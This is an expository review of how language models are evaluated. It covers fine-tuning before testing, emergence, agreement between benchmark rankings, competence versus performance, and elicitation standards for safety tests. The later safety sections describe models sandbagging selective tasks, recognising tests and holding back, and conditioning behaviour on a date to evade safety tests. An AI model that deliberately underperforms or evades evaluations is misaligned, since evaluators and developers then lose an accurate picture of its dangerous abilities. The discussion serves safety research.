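Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. The data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and the lead disappeared. The table also includes 36 instruction-tuned models and five harder benchmarks.

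| Size of the difference between newer and older models (points) | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, base models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, instruction-tuned models | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, instruction-tuned models | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
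| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The researchers also created such a lead themselves. They fine-tuned only the older models on the task data, and the fine-tuned versions scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the difference.

The best evidence about why newer models led on MMLU comes from changing the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead with cloze scoring, in which the prompt doesn't list the options. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Scoring MMLU in cloze form cut their lead to 0.8 points. The newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more. Leaked answers are a less likely explanation, since a model that had memorised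 them should have some advantage in cloze form too. The results on GPQA and MuSR also make leakage less likely. The maintainers of a public leaderboard had picked both benchmarks as unlikely to have leaked, yet newer models led on both until the models were fine-tuned equally.

The GSM8K result is less clear, because no comparable test of question form exists. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models to solve problems they could not solve before. Equal scores afterwards would then show that the older models can catch up, not that the two groups were equally good at arithmetic on release. This is compatible with the main claim of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, since the newer models may have improved through practice. The estimate is also imprecise. In a second version of their analysis, the standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so the analysis could have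 missed a remaining lead of about 6 points.

Giving models the same fine-tuning also changed comparisons between developers. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same curve of accuracy against compute. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking after fine-tuning, and one moved 16 places.

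When models were given the same fine-tuning, one measure of progress per unit of compute since November 2023 fell to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. But newer models often reach the same score as older ones with far fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B and scores about the same, though it takes much less compute to run.

### Apparent jumps with scale

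On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then improve quickly. Researchers call this emergence. It makes a larger model's score difficult to predict from the scores of smaller ones.

Part of such a jump in scores can come from a model's lack of practice with the type of question being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and estimated the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise above chance. They also measured how well a straight line fitted accuracy against the logarithm of compute, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

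| Training questions | Compute at which scores begin to rise (operations) | $R^2$ of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

With 64,000 questions, the rise began at about a twentieth of the original compute, and most of the jump became a steady slope. On GSM8K, 320,000 training problems lowered the compute at which the rise began by a similar factor.

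Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps come from the choice of metric. When a model's probability for the right answer rises, its accuracy doesn't improve until that answer becomes the most probable one. On MMLU, though, the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which takes the probabilities into account. Cloze scoring made the curve smoother, even with accuracy as the metric. For this benchmark, the form of the question seems to matter more than the metric.

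The form of the question also affects when an ability appears within a single training run. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model could retrieve facts to complete sentences after about 70,000 training steps, to answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and to answer multiple-choice questions with a negation after 868,000. A tester who used only the negated questions would have concluded that the model learned the facts much later than it did.

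If fine-tuning moves a jump to weaker models, it might also give warning of one that has not happened yet. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open base models. They measured a model's scale by its pre-training loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token and falls as models improve. They then described the loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise as

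$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + c,$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $k$, $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the results. More examples let the rise begin at a higher loss, in a weaker model. To predict the jump for a model that gets only a few-shot prompt, they set $D$ to the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, which scored at or near chance with a few-shot prompt. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the jump occurred. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They could predict the jump on MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but for CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (grammar) they needed models trained with about half.

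The researchers could already see these jumps in the larger models when they predicted them, and they compared alternative formulas on the same four benchmarks. Their one real forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, but Meta never released a Llama 2 model that size, so the forecast couldn't be tested on one. A factor of four is also little advance notice, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models already score above chance. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already has.

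### Rankings on 24 benchmarks

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are supposed to measure the same skill. One explanation is that models have real strengths and weaknesses, and another is that each was trained on different tasks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested the second explanation by giving every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training data before comparing scores. They call this train-before-test.

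They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both put A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

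Zhang and colleagues used 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark with LoRA, producing 1,464 models in total. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 with zero-shot tests of the released models to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards.

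Five demonstrations in the prompt raised the average tau to 0.61, a gain a little over a third as large as the one from fine-tuning. Few-shot testing therefore removes some of the differences in practice between models, but leaves most of them.

The study also compared benchmark rankings with rankings by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The texts were from 2025, after all the models had been released, so no model could have seen them in training. Agreement between perplexity and benchmark scores was 0.48 for the released models and 0.74 after fine-tuning. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark ranking after it, with a tau of 0.78. This is evidence that fine-tuning reveals a difference that already existed between the models, since the perplexity test involves no task training. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only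 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores.

Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single number per model that explains the most variation in the table of scores. This number explained 70% of the variation between released models and 86% after fine-tuning. Within the Qwen family alone, it explained 93% after fine-tuning. The number was generally higher for models with more pre-training compute.

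Much of this agreement may reflect the wide range of model sizes, since almost any benchmark will put a 14-billion-parameter model above one with 70 million. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size:

| Parameters (billions) | Average tau, as released | Average tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
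| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning helped in every group, but people often choose between models of about the same size, and the choice of benchmark still matters a great deal for that decision. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

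The single factor may also be specific to this kind of test. Only two of the 24 benchmarks require the model to write an answer, and none involves long tasks such as working at a command line. The researchers dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. Dropping them may make the method look more reliable than it would be on a randomly chosen benchmark.

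### Objections to equal training

Giving every model the same training does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a tester could change the ranking by choosing data that suits one model better than another. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

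Many benchmarks have no suitable training data. AIME has no official training set, and the extra data that accompany MMLU are largely reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Snell and colleagues therefore trained on MMLU's test questions and tested on its validation questions. The adjustment also works less well when the training data don't closely match the test. On MMLU Pro, newer models kept a lead of 2.4 points after training on questions that mostly had four options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the test questions from ten options to four, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

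Training settings can also favour some models. With the usual settings, several newer models in that study got worse after fine-tuning, and the researchers had to train them more gently. In a separate check on MMLU, they searched for the best settings only for newer models, which still had no significant lead.

Train-before-test also requires access that testers may not have, because some companies make it hard for customers to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that those companies are at fault. They may be right, but that doesn't help a tester who has to compare a closed model with an open one today.

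Most people use a model as its developer released it. If the firm only wants to write a prompt, model A's 70% is more relevant than model B's 91%, however much A was trained for the task beforehand. Zhang and colleagues accept this. An earlier version of their paper (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, while the final version presents it as a complement to testing models as released. Train-before-test is most useful to people who intend to adapt a model.

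### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel propose a version of train-before-test that needs only one labelled example. Their method first trains the model on that example with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the form of the task. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model writes 32 solutions to each question, and the method rewards those that reach the most common answer. If 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 48, the method treats 48 as correct.

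This procedure removes much of the dependence on training data. On the 500 MATH problems, the choice of the labelled example changed the score by less than one point. The correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while supervised fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

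Training a model on test questions, even without the answers, could raise its score by adapting it to those particular questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the MATH problems and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they were trained on.

The method is most attractive where labels are expensive. It raised the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86% on a benchmark of diagnosing hospital cases. One small Qwen model needed the labelled example. Without it, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority.

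Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost vanished after the new training. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But versions trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead, which fits the earlier evidence from Yue and colleagues that a stronger model's solutions can give a model new abilities.

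Part of the 27 points may come from differences in testing, because the scores before training came from other papers and the scores afterwards from Wang and Heckel's own tests. In a similar comparison with a Llama model, the fine-tuned version fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3% after the extra training, while the base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%. "Familiarity" also understates what the base model gained, because it went through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, much as the other versions had. Still, the result shows that the base model could make most of the same gain with a single correct answer from outside.

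The method still changes the model's weights, so it requires the same access as fine-tuning and doesn't measure the model that users use. It is unsuited to writing code because two correct programs may look so different that a majority vote means little. Like other training on a model's own labels, it can't supply the firm's codes. If a model wrongly files most late refunds under delivery, the vote only makes it do so more consistently.

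## What a low score shows about what a model can do

If the invented firm's model still misfiles most late refunds after a dozen prompts, the firm can buy another model. A safety evaluator has a harder job, because a developer may release a model partly on the evaluator's finding that it can't do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Low scores are the main evidence for such a finding, and how strongly they support it depends on what "can" means.

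### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Both fail, so it takes further evidence to tell whether a failure comes from missing knowledge.

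Researchers who study infants and animals have long had the problem that poor performance can hide knowledge. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but the cause may be poor control of their hands. Psychologists revealed the knowledge with a different test, in which they showed infants puppet shows where some objects floated without support. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

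In another case, a different test confirmed the failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His partial success makes the failure more informative, because he could evidently move his hands well enough and take part in lessons, so the lack of either ability doesn't explain why he never learned the grammar.

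Firestone describes a similar case in which nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to judge whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. All these tasks used simple drawings and a choice between two labels, so the test format can't explain the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think researchers rarely take this care with language models. People readily doubt that a high score reflects competence, but they seldom doubt that a low score reflects a lack of it. One of their examples, from Hu and Frank, is that models often show more knowledge of grammar in their probabilities than in their answers to direct questions, as they also did in the tests in 101 languages. To answer which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child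 have studied" is better English, a model must not only know the grammar but also judge the sentences and report its judgment.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports how much a model's score can depend on the test method. When researchers asked GPT-3 models directly whether sentences were grammatical, accuracy was above chance but low, and the models were biased towards answering "yes". When other researchers compared the probabilities that language models assigned to paired sentences from the same material, the models did almost perfectly on most of the constructions.

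### Trying and succeeding

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have proposed a definition of capability that allows for such failures. They start with two kinds of success that shouldn't count. A model that ignores its input and picks every token at random has some chance of answering an addition problem correctly, but nobody would say it can add. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, its correct answer to 23 + 34 is a coincidence.

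Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings. A model counts as trying when its outputs are best explained as directed at the task, and Harding and Sharadin don't claim that it has intentions.

They suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the input. A model that is adding should change its answer if the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but not if the evaluator rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that is only following an instruction to output 57 fails the first check. The evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest.

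The base model scores 20% because it attempts only a quarter of the questions, and it gets 80% of those right. The 80% is closer to what Harding and Sharadin mean by capability, though the model may have attempted only the easier questions. For this reason, they recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of inputs.

If the base model never attempts the task, the evaluator discards every output, and the zero-shot test gives no evidence about whether the model can do it. The next step is to find a prompt that gets the model to attempt the task. Harding and Sharadin see few-shot prompting as partly a way to do this, and a chain of thought as a way to make the model's attempts more successful. But demonstrations can also teach a rule, as the experiments with invented words showed, and few-shot success is then weaker evidence of what the model could do before it saw them.

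The definition has difficulty with a model that never tries under any prompt. Such a model never tries and fails, so it seems to meet the condition trivially and would count as able to do anything. Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical model whose training has removed every chance that it will produce hate speech. They would say that it has lost the ability, and they offer an amendment from the philosophy of action, which requires that some action by which the model would do the task be practically available to it. An action is available if the model assigns enough probability to the outputs that count as that action. Someone then has to choose how much probability is enough, as with definitions of elicitation.

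A weakness that matters more in practice is that the test for trying can exclude the strongest evidence of inability. A model that can't multiply may produce erratic numbers that change whenever the question is reworded. Those outputs fail the test, so the evaluator discards them. Harding and Sharadin present this as only one possible version of the test, and accept that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model to see what it is doing.

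The test is also ambiguous for the late refunds. A model that always files them under delivery counts as trying to sort by common sense and succeeding, but also as trying to follow the clerks' convention and failing. Whether it "tried and failed" depends on which task the evaluator has in mind.

A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning is harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success is not direct evidence about the original. They do accept it as indirect evidence when the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. In that case, the original probably had the ability already, and the amount of computing power needed could measure how hard the ability was to elicit. But teaching the clerks' rule on late refunds also takes little computing power, so success after a small amount of fine-tuning supports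 the inference only when the training examples could not have supplied what was missing.

Practical decisions often depend on who can change the model or the system around it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce them, but the system of model and filter would lack it. A customer who can only write prompts can't use an ability that requires fine-tuning, but someone who has copied the weights can. An evaluator who reports that a model can't do something has to say who that finding applies to.

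### The inference from a low score

The reasoning behind such a finding has a simple form:

1. The model scored low when the tester made a stated effort to elicit the ability.
2. If the model had the ability, that effort would have shown it.
3. So the model lacks the ability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Testers can check the score, so disputes are nearly always about whether the effort would have revealed the ability. That is a matter of degree. Let $p$ be the evaluator's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the model has the ability, and let $s$ be the chance that the test would reveal it if so. Assume also that a model without the ability always scores low. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is

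$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If the test would reveal the ability nine times in ten ($s = 0.9$), a low score reduces that chance to 9%. If the test would reveal it one time in five ($s = 0.2$), the chance is still 44%, and the evaluator has learned little. Experiments on password-locked models are one way to estimate $s$, to the extent that those models resemble the one under test.

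Part of the uncertainty is statistical. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, it fails $K$ times in a row with probability $(1-q)^K$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/K$. As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out, a model that fails all of 128 attempts may still have a success rate of about 2.3%. The paper treats a rate that low as effectively zero. That is reasonable for the firm, which needs the right code the first time. But someone who can recognise a working answer to a dangerous question might make 100 attempts, which at 2.3% would give them a 90% chance of at least one success. The calculation also applies only to the prompt the tester used.

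In zero-shot tests, premise 2 is best supported when the tester has read the outputs, found real attempts at the task, and seen the model succeed at other tasks in the same format. Firestone's networks met the last of these conditions. A strict parser, poor decoding settings, an unfamiliar answer format or too little computation can each undermine the premise. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats an internal step before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few steps it ranked "jars" higher, and after more steps it ranked "glow sticks" higher. A tester who allowed only a few steps would have recorded a failure of common sense.

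**Few-shot tests.** Demonstrations make it less likely that the model has misunderstood the task. If its answers have the right form but are still wrong, the premise becomes more plausible. The premise fails if there are too few demonstrations to convey a convention, or if they lead the model to use the wrong features, as the negated film reviews did with some models. An evaluator who has tried only one set of demonstrations can't rule this out.

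**Fine-tuned tests.** Training usually gives premise 2 its strongest support because it works directly on whatever is lowering the score. Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks this support into two claims: whatever makes the model underperform on the test also appears during training, and training then removes it.

Both claims can fail. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. One of the test tasks is secretly cooperating with another AI. If the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, only on that task, the training does not address it. With so few tasks, splitting them at random gives little protection against this.

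The second claim depends on the training signal. If people write the demonstrations, the model learns to work as they do, even though its own methods may suit it better. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to imitate the experts could therefore make it worse. Reinforcement learning does not rely on imitation, but it can only reward strategies that the model tries, so it cannot reinforce good strategies that the model avoids.

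Redwood Research doubted that the models available at the time could sandbag selectively. To detect sandbagging, it suggested looking for scores that break the trend from smaller models, or for a model that fails easy problems but solves hard ones. These checks are useful where performance is predictable, but nobody knows how well a model should do at an unfamiliar skill, such as manipulating its own internal activity to fool a monitor.

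The relevant score for judging what a model can do is its highest from zero-shot, few-shot or fine-tuned testing, provided that the tester didn't teach it the ability in the process. The fine-tuned score isn't always the highest, because fine-tuning sometimes lowers scores, as it did for the large grading model on FLASK.

### Abilities that the tester supplied

An evaluator determined not to miss an ability can end up creating it. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the answer and the model only has to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases because copying is the best explanation of the output.

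Training can supply an ability in the same way. Redwood Research gives the example of testing whether a model can behave differently when it sees the year 2024 in its prompt, a skill it could use to evade safety tests. Even GPT-2 could probably learn this with training. Success after such training would show that the skill is easy to teach, but not whether the model already had it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but that weakens the claim that training would have removed any underperformance on the test.

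Earlier training can also let a model do well on a test without having the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. They also cite a study of BERT, an early Google language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from rough rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and its accuracy dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

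Explaining away failures can also lead to the same mistake. One dispute concerns letter puzzles such as "If A B C becomes A B E, what does M N O become?" Models did as well as people, but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a programming tool.

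Millière and Rathkopf side with the reply because they see counting as a separate demand. They ask whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that produce its successes. This test is sensible, but applying it requires knowledge of the model's workings that evaluators seldom have. Without that knowledge, someone can call any missing step a separate demand and credit the model with the rest. A model that fails because it lacks a counting tool also still can't do the puzzle for users who don't have one.

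METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, warns in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* that evaluators who treat some failures as spurious will overestimate the model's ability if those failures were real. A useful check is to give the same help to a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If its score rises as much, the help probably supplied the answer.

### People and models on nested sentences

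Comparisons with people are hard to make fairly, because people arrive at a test having been told what it is about. A dispute over grammar turned on this. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested whether four language models could match verbs to their subjects in sentences with one clause inside another. Two examples given by Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, show the difference between the easy and the hard version:

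- The keys that the man holds are for his car.
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car.

In both sentences, the model has to prefer "holds" to "hold". The models were almost perfect on sentences like the shorter one. With three more words between "man" and "holds", they scored below the 50% expected by chance. People did better than the models on the long sentences. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the kind of structured processing that is a hallmark of human language.

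A model with no sensitivity to grammar should get about half the answers right, so a score below 50% is odd evidence that an ability is missing. Something in the long sentences was consistently leading the models to the wrong form.

Andrew Lampinen objected that the people in the earlier experiments had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. He prompted two versions of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model with either two or eight example sentences.

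| Condition | Result on the hard nested sentences |
|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues' models, no prompt | Below chance |
| Chinchilla 7B, two examples | At least as good as people, and better on the more complex sentences |
| Chinchilla 70B, two examples | Better than people on almost all of them |
| Both Chinchilla models, eight examples | Clearly better again |

According to Lappin, the two-example prompt contained less information than the instructions given to people. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models also did well on sentences more deeply nested than any tested on people.

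Two sentences can hardly teach a model how English verbs agree with their subjects, so the prompt probably elicited an ability that Chinchilla already had. It is less clear whether the older models had it, since they included versions of GPT-2, which are much smaller than Chinchilla. The difference in the table therefore reflects both the prompt and the larger model. Lampinen's results refute the general claim that models of this type can't process nested clauses, but they don't show whether the models in the first experiment could have done so with a prompt.

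The same question applies to the people's scores, because training with feedback may have taught people a strategy for the task as well as explaining it. If so, the people in the original comparison had some teaching that the models did not, and neither score measured untrained ability.

Lappin also concludes that models succeed by different means from people. A model keeps the whole sentence available while it processes the verb, whereas people have limited memory and find each extra layer harder. Millière and Rathkopf warn against taking such a difference as proof that the model lacks real competence. They argue that competence depends on whether the model's method works on new cases. For example, a model with a general method for adding can add even if no person adds that way, unlike a model that has only memorised a long list of sums.

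### People given odd instructions

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) made conditions more equal by giving people as little help as the models had. They repeated Webson and Pavlick's earlier test, in which the real task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The instructions were sometimes misleading or irrelevant. Each person answered one test question, with no examples or feedback, before seeing any others. For the misleading instructions, they chose questions where following the instruction always gave the wrong answer on the real task.

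When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0% on the real task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, scored 60%. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its results varied widely.

People scored 0% because they followed the instructions, not because they couldn't tell whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored high partly because they didn't follow the instructions. A low score can therefore be evidence of failure on a test meant to measure the skill, but of success on one meant to measure instruction-following.

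People and models behaved alike when given irrelevant instructions. One prompt inserted a complaint about the inflections of Middle English between the two sentences. People still judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, and got 79% right, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. Webson and Pavlick had treated this behaviour as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do, before it was found in people too.

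In a small pilot study, students answered 32 questions under a single instruction, and some were told after each answer whether it was right for the real task. One student whose instruction was about paraphrase soon worked out the real task from the feedback and ignored the instruction. Of those asked about grammar, one worked out the real task and another stayed confused. So examples can override instructions for some people too. Webson and colleagues conclude that few-shot tests probably measure competence better, although they would not discard zero-shot evidence.

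### Elicitation in safety tests

Safety evaluators usually want an upper limit on what a model will do after release. Redwood Research distinguishes two such limits, which need different evidence. The first is on what people could get the model to do by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building tools around it. The second is on what the model might do by itself in response to something in real use that was absent from the tests.

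To estimate the limit on what users can get from a model, the evaluator hires a team to stand in for them. If 100 full-time contractors can't get a dangerous result, a lone terrorist with the same access probably can't either, because he has less labour and skill to draw on. This argument works only while access stays the same. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the team would have to stand in for everyone who will ever work on the model, which no team can do. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the evaluator can repeat the tests as prompting and fine-tuning methods improve.

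A skilled team is not enough to establish the limit on the model's own behaviour. If the model recognises tests and holds back, the team may fail for a reason that won't apply after release. The evaluator also needs an argument that every plausible cause of underperformance is absent or removed by training. For prompted tests, Redwood Research recommends using a version of the model trained to help with any request, so that ordinary refusals don't lower the score. It considers selective sandbagging the main cause that such training might miss.

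Since no method is exact, Redwood Research also allows for a safety margin. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but in trials on altered models its tests have underestimated known abilities by up to 15 points. It should then add the safeguards when the measured score reaches 35%. The margin is reliable only if those trials are, and it must be larger if better prompts or tools are likely to appear before the next test.

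Several public bodies and non-profits have turned these ideas into guidance. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that tests without elicitation may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. Its methods include agent scaffolds (programs that guide a model through a task step by step) and groups of models that criticise one another's answers. METR (2024) published guidelines on elicitation with its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, and recommends them for any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. The guidelines also cover how to get a meaningful estimate when some of the ability may remain hidden, and list checks to run on the results.

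The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way it will ordinarily be used. The examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and more computing power when the model answers, so a test with a single default prompt would fall short.

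Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to start a year later.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk. A simple test might be enough for a very small model. But a low score on such a test can't by itself justify the exemption for a leading model, because the developer would first have to show that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

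In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the elicitation that eight developers had reported for their main models with what the code requires. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it listed flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first addresses misleadingly low scores caused by too little room to compute, and the second addresses those caused by too few attempts. Neither would reveal an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, and they have to show again for those that a low score reflects a lack of ability.
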